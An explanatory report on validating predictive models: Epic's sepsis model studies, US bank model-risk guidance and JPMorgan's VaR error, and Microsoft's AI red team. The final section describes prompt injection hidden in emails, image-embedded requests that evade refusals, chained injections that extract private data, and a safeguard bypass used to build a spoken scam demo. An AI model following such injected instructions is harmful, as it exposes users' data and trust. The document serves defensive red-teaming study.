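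Some of the model's inputs also reflect what clinicians already suspect. A doctor who orders antibiotics or a blood culture may already suspect sepsis, so a model that uses those orders can appear to predict sepsis when its score partly reflects the doctor's judgement. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage. They tested for it on 77,582 Michigan stays by changing which scores they counted. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis, and to 0.47 when they also excluded scores from after the first sign of treatment, such as an order for antibiotics, fluids or a blood culture. In 85% of sepsis cases, that first sign came before the patient met the definition.

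The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) compares the last result to a coin toss. Leakage probably explains only part of the fall. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders, and its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 under the same restriction. Sepsis is harder for any model to predict earlier, when the record contains less information. The AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, about 0.06 more than the simple model's, which suggests that the extra drop came from its reliance on clinicians' actions.

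Patients differ between hospitals too. Sepsis is easier to predict in an emergency department, where some patients have sprained ankles and others have pneumonia, than in intensive care, where nearly everyone has alarming test results. In the Massachusetts data, the AUC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A vendor that tests on a broad mix of patients can therefore report a higher score than a specialist hospital will get, even if both measure it correctly.

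An alert is less likely to be correct where sepsis is rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. At a hospital where 2% of patients developed sepsis, the original model, with the sensitivity and specificity measured at Michigan, would have a positive predictive value of about 4%, a third of Michigan's.

### Epic's reply

Epic told reporters that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up and ignored the tuning that each hospital should do before using the model. It considered their threshold suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and recommended a higher one for ward doctors and nurses. But the researchers' threshold was the one Michigan Medicine had adopted, and it fell within Epic's recommended range. Raising it would have reduced false alarms, but the model, which already missed two-thirds of cases, would have missed even more. A higher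 threshold also could not have improved the AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The researchers had stressed that only 7% of sepsis patients were both missed by a clinician and caught by the model. These appear to be the same people, since 183 is 7% of all 2,552 sepsis cases. Finding them would have been valuable, but the model flagged roughly 6,900 hospital stays, or about 38 for each of these patients. A validation study can't show whether that is worthwhile, because the answer depends on how much work each check takes and what else the nurses would be doing.

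The researchers also complained that vendors' performance documents are confidential and not peer reviewed. Epic replied that its customers can see the full formula and the accuracy figures. That access helps only customers who have someone able to check the figures. In *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, an editorial published with the study, Habib, Lin and Grant (2021) urged health systems to support data scientists who can do so.

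### The second version

Epic released a new version of the model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and Epic trained it to predict Sepsis-3 cases. Hospitals can also train it on their own past patients, which addresses much of the problem of using a model on a different population from the one it was trained on.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version on 227,091 visits to four US health systems, all of which had trained it locally. To make the sites comparable, they set each site's threshold to catch 60% of cases. The last column below is calculated from the positive predictive value.

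| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Positive predictive value | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 6.7 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 2.8 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 3.0 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 4.0 |

The model had its best AUC at MetroHealth, in Cleveland, but four in five alerts there were false. Although it ranked patients less well in Oregon, its alerts were more likely to be right there because sepsis was more than three times as common. A hospital also can't simply copy another's alert threshold. Michigan would have caught well under 60% of its sepsis cases if it had used Emory's threshold of 37.

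The new version did better than the original at every site. On the same patients, the original had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14%. Comparing the new AUCs with the 0.63 from 2021 would exaggerate the improvement, because the newer study used a different definition of sepsis and included people who visited the emergency department and went home.

The 60% sensitivity also excludes some patients with sepsis. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded anyone who met the definition of sepsis during that time. At Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases. If those cases are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

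When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis), the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Among the cases the model caught, the median alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first such order, depending on the site. This is a clear improvement on the original model, which gave a median warning of zero minutes in two Texas emergency departments, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024).

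Dutta and colleagues found more mixed results in Massachusetts. The AUC for Sepsis-3 held up when they excluded scores recorded after the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotics, but fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they excluded those recorded after the first lactate test. They conclude that performance did not significantly degrade before clinicians recognised sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with that drop. Under Sepsis-3, a case counts only if someone ordered a culture and antibiotics, so neither study can show whether the model finds patients with sepsis whom clinicians never treat for it.

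Another evaluation, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, appeared in June 2026 and reports an AUC of 0.86 with about six false alerts for every true one. None of these studies tested whether the new version saves lives. Dutta and colleagues cite one study in which the odds of death from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts from Epic's model. That study compared patients before and after the change and identified them from billing codes, so the odds may have fallen because the hospital began to record milder cases.

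Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the second version of the model in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Testing a model before anyone sees its scores

Mass General Brigham tested Epic's sepsis model before deciding whether to use it. Its staff first matched each input to the model with a field in the hospitals' records. They then trained the model on about 250,000 visits from early 2023 and used it to score every adult patient every 15 minutes from March to August 2024. The system stored the scores without showing them to anyone, so they couldn't affect treatment or, through treatment, the record of who had sepsis. The team also checked 35 patient records by hand to confirm that its automated definitions worked, and looked for week-to-week changes in performance.

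The hospitals could use this silent test to compare the trade-offs at different alert thresholds. At a threshold of nine, the model would catch 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, but it would flag 21% of all visits, and only 11% of those alerts would be right. The model was also poorly calibrated, so a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. No threshold produced alerts that were right more than half the time.

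### Which hospitals test their models

Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of more than 2,400 US hospitals for *Health Affairs* in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias, such as a higher rate of false alarms for one racial group. Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them than hospitals that relied on a vendor's, probably because building and testing take similar skills.

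The following year's survey shows some progress. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that among hospitals using predictive AI, the share testing all or most of their models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. The share testing at least some barely changed, reaching 82% and 74%. Few hospitals said they tested none, but 15% answered "don't know" about accuracy and 21% about bias, even though the survey went to whoever knew most about the hospital's information technology, usually its chief information officer. About half of hospitals responded, and they didn't have to say how thorough their tests were, so actual testing may be worse than reported.

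Independent hospitals were the least likely to test their models. 41% of them tested all or most models for accuracy and 31% for bias, compared with 76% and 62% of hospitals in larger systems. Rural and government-owned hospitals also tested less than average, while for-profit hospitals tested most, at 83% for both accuracy and bias.

Money and staff explain part of this, but small hospitals also have too few patients. The two smallest hospitals in the Massachusetts study, each with fewer than 25 beds, together recorded 19 sepsis cases in five and a half months under the Medicare-based definition. One more missed case would lower the measured sensitivity by about five percentage points. Hospitals like these would probably learn more by pooling their data than by testing alone.

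### Who does the testing, and who can switch a model off

Doctors, nurses, engineers and data scientists took part in the 2021 Michigan study. Each group contributes something the others lack. For example, an engineer can extract the model's scores but may not know that a particular order means a doctor suspects sepsis.

In Chang's survey, 74% of hospitals using predictive models held more than one person or group accountable for evaluating them. Hospitals most often named a dedicated AI committee (66%), followed by department heads (60%), and 41% named IT staff. Chang and colleagues compare this to banks, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check a model. But a hospital that names four accountable groups may have given none of them the final say. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a voluntary certification for responsible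 AI use that covers monitoring and validation (HIT Consultant, 2026).

The survey had no question about who may switch a model off. Whoever sets the alert threshold can effectively do this by raising the threshold until no alerts appear. At Michigan, the operations committee set it. Singh argued in 2021 that hospitals need models they can easily test and turn off if they prove useless. Yet Michigan was using the original model for live alerts before it moved to the second version in November 2024, more than three years after the study. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently side by side, but couldn't because the four health systems relied on the alerts for patient care.

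## Independent model validation in banks

American bank regulators have long expected the people who check a model to be able to get it changed or restricted. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set this out most fully in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7. The OCC had issued guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997 and on model validation in 2000, and the 2011 guidance also covered how banks build, use and govern their models. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

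In both texts a model is a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as the value of a bond or the chance that a borrower will default. Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. An accurate model can still carry high model risk if it is misused. For example, a bank that used a good mortgage model for credit cards would be relying on a model that nobody had tested on card customers.

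### Effective challenge

The main safeguard in both texts is effective challenge, which is critical review by people who can get a model changed. In 2011 the agencies said it depends on "incentives, competence, and influence". The conditions in the 2026 version are expertise, independence and standing. These are nearly the same, although "incentives" also covered pay and company culture. Banks could, for example, tie validators' pay to the quality of their reviews.

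A validator without expertise may run the standard tests and miss the one that matters for the model at hand. A validator without independence may see the fault and play it down, perhaps because the head of lending decides their bonus. A validator without standing writes an accurate report that the bank doesn't act on. An outside validator describes this last failure in *Model Validation Need Not Be a Blood Sport*, published by GARP, an association of risk managers. When a model is terrible, the client may treat the validators as villains and disregard or deride their report.

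The people who use a model also challenge it, but the Federal Reserve and OCC pointed out that they are less likely to question a result that works to their advantage and may assume a model is sound because its results look good for the bank.

The agencies suggested judging validators' influence by whether the bank has changed its models, or how it uses them, after their reviews. This is better evidence than an organisation chart, but a bank that gave too much weight to the number of changes would reward validators for finding fault. The validator writing for GARP feels some of that pressure, and wonders whether clients will take a review seriously if it finds nothing wrong.

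### Validating a credit-default model

Suppose a bank with $60 billion in assets builds a model to predict whether personal loan applicants will default within a year. The bank plans to lend to anyone whose predicted risk is below 10%.

The model first needs an entry in the model inventory, the bank's record of the models it is developing or using. Under SR 11-7, an entry would cover the model's purpose, inputs, outputs and restrictions, the people responsible for building and validating it, and the dates of past and planned reviews. The inventory also helps the bank see risks that its models share. If the models for loans, cards and overdrafts all use the same faulty income data, all three could produce errors at the same time.

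The bank then decides how thorough the validation should be. SR 26-2 bases this on the model's inherent risk, which rises with its complexity and the number of assumptions behind it, and on its materiality, which depends on how much business it affects and what it is used for. A model that decides who gets a loan from a $2 billion portfolio needs much more thorough validation than one that forecasts demand for leaflets.

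#### Conceptual soundness

The validators begin with the design. They read the developers' documentation to check whether the data, assumptions and choice of variables suit the intended use. They find that the developers used only loans made in the bank's own branches, although the bank now also receives applications through brokers. The data also cover only people to whom the bank lent, so the model was trained without outcomes for applicants the bank turned away.

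The validators next change the inputs slightly to see how the predictions respond, which is called sensitivity analysis. An applicant with an income of $40,000 has a predicted risk of 4%, but the same applicant with an income of $39,900 has a predicted risk of 9%. A jump like this suggests that the model is unstable, so they ask the developers to explain it.

#### Outcomes analysis

Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what happened. One form, back-testing, uses data from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. The outcomes also have to be measured over the same horizon as the forecast, so testing a model that predicts defaults within a year requires loans that are at least a year old, of which our bank has 10,000.

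| Predicted risk | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2% | 5,000 | 50 | 52 | 1.0% |
| 2% to 4% | 3,000 | 90 | 98 | 3.3% |
| 4% to 10% | 2,000 | 160 | 240 | 12.0% |
| Total | 10,000 | 300 | 390 | 3.9% |

If borrowers defaulted independently, chance alone would usually keep the total between about 267 and 333. The true range is wider because a factory closure or a recession can cause many borrowers to default at once. Even so, 390 defaults need an explanation, and 80 of the 90 extra defaults are in the riskiest group.

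The model still ranks borrowers correctly, since the actual default rate rises from each group to the next. A validator who tested only its ranking would pass it. But its calibration is wrong, which matters because the bank sets interest rates from the predicted risks. At a loss of $6,000 for each default, the 90 extra defaults would cost the bank $540,000 that it had not priced in.

The validators trace most of the excess to loans that came through brokers. Under SR 11-7, a bank should not use a model with significant deficiencies until it has resolved them, except under very tight constraints. The validators could therefore approve the model for branch customers and bar it from broker loans. After the developers recalibrate the model, the bank can test the old and new versions on the same loans. If the new version does no better, the bank should expect to do more work on it.

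#### Ongoing monitoring

Once the model is in use, the bank has to wait a year to learn whether its new loans default, but it can watch for early signs such as missed first payments. Under the 2011 guidance, banks should also check that the data and code still work as designed, and compare the model's results with a benchmark, such as a credit bureau's score. Agreement with the benchmark is only mildly reassuring, because both may be based on data from the same prosperous years.

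Validators can also learn from loan officers' decisions to overrule the model. Suppose officers approve 200 people whose predicted risk is above 10%, and only eight default when the model implied at least 20. The officers evidently have information that the model doesn't use, perhaps that these applicants recently moved to the country and have short credit histories but steady jobs. The Federal Reserve and OCC treated a pattern of successful overrides as a sign that the model needs revision.

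#### Use before validation is complete

Validation usually comes before a model's first use, but both texts allow exceptions. The 2011 guidance mainly had exceptions for banks that lacked the data for a full validation. It also let control staff grant temporary exceptions, with deadlines for finishing the validation and limits on the model's use. SR 26-2 gives "an urgent business need" as its example. The bank should then tell those affected about the model's limitations and consider controls such as closer monitoring. For the loan model, it might cap lending at $20 million until the validators finish. Urgency is a riskier reason for an exception than missing data, because the people who call a model urgent are usually those who most want to use it.

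#### Models from vendors

If the bank had bought its loan model, it would face much the same problem as the hospitals that bought Epic's, because the vendor might keep the code and development data secret. SR 11-7 calls for banks to obtain the vendor's test results and a statement of the product's limitations, to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarks, and to compare the predictions with their own customers' outcomes. Banks also need a plan in case the vendor withdraws the product. SR 26-2 keeps most of this in shorter form and allows either the bank's own staff or outsiders to do the validation.

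#### Internal audit

Internal auditors check whether the validators did their work on time and with enough independence and skill, whether the inventory is complete, and whether the lending staff are obeying the ban on broker loans. They do not validate the loan model again. In 2011 the agencies added that auditors who carry out some of the validation should not assess the whole framework. The 2026 text describes a similar role, but only "in cases where" a bank includes internal audit in its model risk management.

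### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

Less than a year after regulators issued SR 11-7, a separate group of reviewers at JPMorgan Chase approved a model with a serious error. The bank's chief investment office had built a huge position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. It lost about $6 billion on them in 2012.

The office measured its risk by value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely. A portfolio with a one-day VaR of $100 million at the 95% level should lose more than that on about one trading day in 20. Banks set limits on VaR, so a model that produces a lower figure lets traders take more risk before they reach the limit.

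In January 2012 the bank was exceeding its VaR limit. According to the bank's slides, the *CIO Task Force Update*, senior management temporarily raised the firm-wide limit "in anticipation of lower VaR" from a new model for the derivatives portfolio. The independent Model Review Group approved that model in late January, so managers were counting on the result before the reviewers had finished. When the new model came into use, the investment office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, as the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in March 2013.

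The bank's task force published its own report in January 2013. It described a model that ran on a series of spreadsheets, with staff copying data by hand from one to the next. The reviewers knew that this could cause mistakes. They approved the model on the understanding that the investment office would automate the calculation, but nobody checked whether it had. They also required only limited back-testing. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because of pressure from the investment office, and that this may have made them more willing to overlook the model's operational flaws.

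Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reported that one flaw, an error in a spreadsheet formula, lowered the VaR. Forensic Legibility's *Case 088*, an unsigned case study, explains that the formula divided the change between two numbers by their sum instead of their average. Suppose the annual cost of insuring a company's debt rises from 100 to 110 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The change is 10 and the average is 105, so the relative change is 9.5%. Dividing by the sum, 210, gives 4.8%. Because the sum of two numbers is twice their average, the error halved every measured change and made the market look half as volatile as it was.

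A reviewer who understood the model's theory perfectly could still have missed this mistake, because it lay in how somebody had typed the formula. Recalculating a few cells by hand would probably have exposed it. The sudden halving of the VaR was also a reason to look harder, but managers had been expecting it. Michael Cavanagh, who led the task force, blamed the mistakes on "sloppy implementation", according to IBTimes UK's *JP Morgan Earnings*. He said the bank had since strengthened the review group and reviewed all its VaR models for market risk.

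Forensic Legibility puts more weight on who proposed the change. The investment office was allowed to replace the measure used to check whether it was within its limits, and reviewers asked whether the new method was defensible without giving enough weight to that conflict of interest. This criticism seems right, although banning such proposals would go too far, since the traders' unit is often the first to notice that a model is out of date. A better rule would have kept the old model running beside the new one, with the old limit in force, until somebody had explained why their results differed.

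The faulty model did not create the position, and a correct one might not have prevented the loss, because managers had already responded to one breach by raising the limit instead of reducing the risk. But the bank had built most of the position by 23 March, and the model understated its risk for much of that time.

### What changed in 2026

SR 26-2 is much shorter than SR 11-7 and asks less of banks.

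| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | "All banks", in proportion to their use of models | "Most relevant" to those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Methods covered | Any that use theory to turn data into "quantitative estimates" | Only "complex" ones, excluding "simple arithmetic calculations, such as those found within spreadsheets" |
| Regular review | "At least annually" | Timing and frequency "vary" with the model and its use |
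| Validators | Generally people who "do not have a stake" in the verdict | Quality depends on rigour "rather than on organizational structure" |
| Serious faults | Use of the model "should not be allowed", or only under tight constraints | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment "may be warranted" |
| Departures from the guidance | Banks should meet "supervisory expectations" | "Will not result in supervisory criticism" |

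Some of these changes are smaller than they look. The 2011 text already allowed a community bank with a few simple models to do much less than a large one. The guidance may also still be relevant to a bank below the $30 billion threshold if it has many complex models. In 2025 the OCC had already told community banks that they did not have to validate their models every year (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

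The exclusion of simple spreadsheets would not have exempted JPMorgan's model, which used statistical theory to estimate losses. But SR 11-7 described spreadsheets as "particularly prone to model risk" and had banks check that their code was correct. The new text contains neither point, so a validator who relied on it alone could easily overlook the kind of mistake JPMorgan made.

The most important change is in enforcement. SR 26-2 "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements". The summary in FDIC's *Agencies Revise Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. The guidance itself omits the word "alone", but a footnote makes the same reservation by stating that regulators may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner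 who finds that our bank never validated its loan model therefore can't criticise it merely for departing from the guidance, and would have to argue that lending $2 billion on an untested model is itself unsafe. That argument is reasonable, but harder to make before the loans go bad.

### Does validation need a separate department?

Under SR 11-7, independence was "not an end in itself". Banks could support it with separate reporting lines, but it "should be judged by actions and outcomes". Developers could do some of the validation if an independent party reviewed their work and added its own checks. SR 26-2 keeps "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" as a condition of effective challenge, but drops the requirement that an independent party review developers' validation work.

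There are good reasons to care less about whether validators work in a separate department. Such a department can be slow, and its staff may know too little about the business to find anything important. A developer on the credit-card team, who understands default models and has no stake in the loan model, may be best able to spot its flaws. For a small bank, a full-time validation unit could cost more than the errors it would catch. JPMorgan had a separate review group, but that did not prevent its losses.

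Yet JPMorgan's reviewers hurried under pressure from a unit they did not work for. Reviewers who reported to the head of that unit would have found it even harder to refuse. Outsiders can also check reporting lines easily, but they can judge the rigour of a review only by reading it closely or waiting for the model to fail. A bank that wants to save money can merge its validators with its developers and sincerely promise that their reviews will be as rigorous as before. Because examiners have less power to criticise departures from the guidance, they have less leverage to hold the bank to that promise.

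The agencies are right that rigour matters most, but keeping validators separate from developers protects that rigour when a review becomes inconvenient. A sensible bank would use separate validators for models that could cause serious losses and let qualified colleagues from other teams review the rest. It would also give all reviewers the power to stop a model's use, because independence would not have helped JPMorgan's reviewers enforce a condition that nobody followed up.

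### Generative and agentic AI

Footnote 3 of SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other kinds of AI. It would apply to the loan model whether the bank had built it with logistic regression or a neural network, but not to a chatbot that explained the bank's decisions to applicants.

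SR 11-7 did not clearly cover such a chatbot either, because it applied only to methods with quantitative output, but it said that banks should subject more qualitative methods to "a rigorous control process". The new footnote gives banks more discretion, saying that their own risk management and governance practices should guide their choice of controls for anything outside the guidance.

Banks can still apply much of the method to a chatbot. They can list it in the inventory, restrict its use, monitor it and have someone outside the development team challenge it. Assessing conceptual soundness and doing outcomes analysis are harder when another company trained the language model and there is no single correct answer to compare its output with.

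The boundary is also hard to maintain in practice. Suppose a language model reads applicants' bank statements and passes their monthly income to the loan model. The guidance covers the quality of the loan model's inputs, even though it does not cover the language model that produces them. If the language model sometimes counts a transfer between an applicant's own accounts as salary, the loan model will underestimate the risk, and its validators can hardly ignore the language model's error.

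In April 2026 the OCC announced that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management, particularly banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request invites comments from banks and the public but would not itself provide guidance on how to validate a chatbot.

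## Microsoft's central AI red team

Microsoft has a central team that attacks the company's own AI products to find how they can fail. It grew out of older Microsoft red teams and became a separate team in 2018. At first it looked for ordinary security flaws and vulnerability to evasion attacks, in which someone alters an input so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's AI red team ran more than 80 operations on over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. Some products were models that customers reach through the cloud, and others were systems built around models, such as plugins and Microsoft's copilot assistants. In 2021 the team mostly tested application security. As Microsoft put language models into Bing Chat and its copilots, the team increasingly also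 looked for harmful content, such as hate speech or encouragement of self-harm. It still looks for ways to steal data or run unauthorised code.

Microsoft employees wrote the paper and chose which operations to describe. Their account is a good guide to the team's methods but weaker evidence of how effective the team is.

### Five parts of an attack

The team uses one five-part scheme to describe problems as different as a stolen password and an abusive reply. The system is the product under test, and the actor is the person whom the red-teamer imitates. The techniques are the steps that this person takes, which the team matches where possible to MITRE ATT&CK and MITRE ATLAS, two public catalogues of attack methods. The weakness is the flaw that lets the steps succeed, and the impact is the resulting harm.

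| Part | Email assistant | Chatbot | Video application |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Assistant that summarises a user's email | Chatbot built on a language model | AI service that processes uploaded videos |
| Actor | Scammer | Person in distress | Attacker |
| Techniques | Hiding instructions in an email | Talking about depression or self-harm over several turns | Scanning the service, then uploading a malicious file |
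| Weakness | The model confuses instructions with data | Inadequate safety training | An outdated video component |
| Impact | The user follows a link that steals data or installs malware | Harm to the user's mental health | Access to internal resources |

The person in distress is not trying to break anything. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful reply is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker works to get it, and they complain that most safety research assumes an attacker. The flaw in the video case was outside the AI model, so a red team that tested only the model would have missed it.

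### Choosing what to attack

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting with possible harms and working backwards to the attacks that could cause them. A team that starts with a favourite technique may find failures that would never hurt anyone. Identifying the harms means considering what the system can do and where people will use it. The email assistant, for example, reads private messages and writes text that a busy person is likely to trust. It could pass on a dangerous link, reveal something confidential or leave out a deadline, and it could cause more kinds of harm if it could also send email.

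Each harm suggests who might be involved. The dangerous link involves a scammer who knows the victim's address but has no access to Microsoft's computers. The missing deadline involves an employee with a full inbox and no attacker. *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) describes a similar start at Google, where the AI red team defines an attacker's capabilities and goals before it plans any attack. The team also reviews recent research to separate practical attacks from those still too theoretical to carry out.

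The team then has to set the scope. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* lists questions for this stage, including which version is being tested, which safeguards are in place and how much risk is acceptable. For the email assistant, the scope should include the mail filter and the screen that displays the summary, because the filter might remove hidden text before the model reads it and the screen might turn a harmless-looking web address into a clickable link.

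Knowing a model's abilities also saves the team from spending time on attacks that probably wouldn't work. For example, a large model may understand instructions disguised in an encoding that a small one can't read, so the team can skip that test on the small model. When the team tested Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at following instructions, which made them more useful but may also make them more likely to follow an attacker's instructions.

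### Probing by hand and by machine

The red-teamers begin with simple attacks. They send emails containing hidden instructions to a test account, ask the assistant for a summary and read its response. This form of prompt injection can work because language models often struggle to distinguish the developer's instructions from the data they are supposed to summarise.

Much academic research is about more elaborate attacks, which are optimised mathematically using a model's internal calculations. These attacks take a lot of computing power and usually require full access to the model, which a scammer would not have. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often work as well or better. In one operation, a model that accepts both images and text usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the same kind of request appeared as words on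 an image.

Attackers can also combine simple techniques. In another operation, the team used prompt injections to learn which internal functions an application had, then used another to make the application write a script that called them. Running the script let the team extract private user data. Someone who tested each step separately might have rated them all as minor.

Once a red-teamer has found an attack that works, software can vary and repeat it. Microsoft's tool for this is PyRIT, which it has released publicly. PyRIT supplies collections of prompts, converts them into other forms, runs attacks over several turns and scores the replies. For the email assistant, testing 20 wordings of one attack in five languages, with ten attempts at each version, takes 1,000 trials. Repeating each version helps the team estimate how often the attack works. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who co-wrote the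 paper, told IT Brew that such work is "really hard" to do manually.

People outside the company can add variety that a program may lack. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a public contest to attack a simulated email client, in which more than 800 participants submitted over 200,000 prompts. Microsoft turned these into a public dataset for research on defences. Publishing attack tools and prompts also helps attackers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that both attackers and defenders could use PyRIT.

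Automated scoring suits some harms better than others. A program can easily check whether a summary contains the scammer's link, and a language model can usually recognise explicit sexual content. Judging a reply about medicine, cybersecurity or chemical weapons takes an expert. If the assistant shortens a message from a clinic, a doctor may have to decide whether the missing detail matters. The team is working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for conversations with distressed users. These guidelines give examples of acceptable and risky replies and rank the possible harms by severity.

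Harm can also depend on language and culture. The team tested the Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. Although the later stages of training had used only English, refusals and resistance to attack carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. All four languages are widely written, so the result may not hold for languages with less text.

### Writing up, fixing and retesting

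Bullwinkel and colleagues say little about how the team writes up its findings, but their five-part scheme is a natural outline. A useful report on the email assistant would name the version tested, the actor, the steps, the weakness and the harm. It would also give the number of successes, such as 120 summaries with the scammer's link in 1,000 trials. Microsoft publishes a scale, called a bug bar, for rating the severity of AI security flaws and harmful content.

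Harmful content is harder to rate than a traditional security flaw, which an engineer can usually reproduce and explain. After a model gives one offensive reply, the team may not know how likely it is to happen again, why it happened or which other prompts would cause it. People may also disagree about whether the reply was offensive.

The red team's job is to identify risks, and product teams have the staff and budget to fix them. In the video case, the product team replaced the outdated component and moved it to an isolated environment. The engineers who built a product know best how to repair it, and the red team doesn't have to judge its own repairs. But the product team also has a launch to prepare, and unless somebody has to confirm the fix, a finding can be neglected, like the condition that JPMorgan's reviewers set and nobody followed up on.

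For the email assistant, the product team might use spotlighting, a Microsoft technique that marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's instructions. Such defences reduce the risk but don't remove it. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted text could produce any output, including private information from its input. A fix outside the model may therefore be safer, such as an interface that never makes links from unknown senders clickable.

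The retest should repeat the original 1,000 trials and add new variants, in case the repair blocks only the wording in the report. It should also include ordinary emails, as in NatWest's green-teaming, to check whether the repair wrongly blocks them. Microsoft accepted some wrongful blocking in its image generator MAI-Image-1. After testers noticed that an innocent prompt about people on a trampoline could produce pictures of children, the developers made the child-safety filter more sensitive.

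Microsoft put the Phi-3 models through several rounds of attack and repair, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call break-fix cycles. These cycles cannot prove a model safe, and their paper cites theoretical work showing that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. The practical aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain.

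Outsiders keep finding flaws after release. Microsoft's security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, and over 600 became full AI safety or security cases. In one incident, external researchers found that someone could use Copilot to open files without leaving the usual audit log record. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security logs and found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. It also fixed the flaw.

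### How red-teaming differs from benchmarking

Safety benchmarks compare models by their scores on a fixed set of prompts. At Microsoft, partner teams run these tests, using public datasets such as DecodingTrust and Toxigen. The red team looks for failures in a particular product, including kinds of harm that no dataset yet covers.

New model abilities can create new kinds of harm. When newer models seemed more persuasive than earlier chatbots, the red team investigated whether a model could run a scam. The team bypassed the model's safeguards and connected it to speech software, producing a system that could hold a spoken conversation with a victim. A benchmark would have revealed this possibility only if someone had already thought to test for it. The demonstration did not show how many people such a system would deceive.

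Benchmarks are better than red-teaming for comparing models. If the email assistant's developers had to choose between two models, they could test both with the same 500 known injection attacks. Red-teamers who spent a week on each model might try different attacks or improve with practice, so their results would not be comparable.

Some operations combine red-teaming with measurement. To look for gender bias in an image generator, the red team wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without specifying their gender. It generated 50 images from each prompt and labelled the people in them by hand. Choosing the prompts was red-teaming and counting the results was measurement, and another team could reuse the prompts as a benchmark. Bullwinkel and colleagues see this as one way the two activities complement each other.

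### Reviews before release

The red team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, about one and a half times as many as in 2024. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft staff submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for review before release. Although the periods differ and one operation can cover several products, most launches evidently depend on other tests. Microsoft uses the red team for new and high-impact technologies, while product teams assess their own work against the company's Responsible AI Standard.

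A review begins with a few factual questions about the product. Software uses the answers to estimate the product's risk and assign requirements, and specialists then advise the team. People who know little about AI risk can therefore start the process, but the software could assign the wrong requirements if an employee forgets that a feature reads external email. Microsoft has added quality checks to catch unsuitable assessments.

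Some products also need a Sensitive Uses review, which the company's Office of Responsible AI oversees. A product needs this review if it could seriously affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Teams submitted more than 450 cases in the same 12 months, out of more than 1,900 since 2019. More than 30% involved agents or similar autonomous features.

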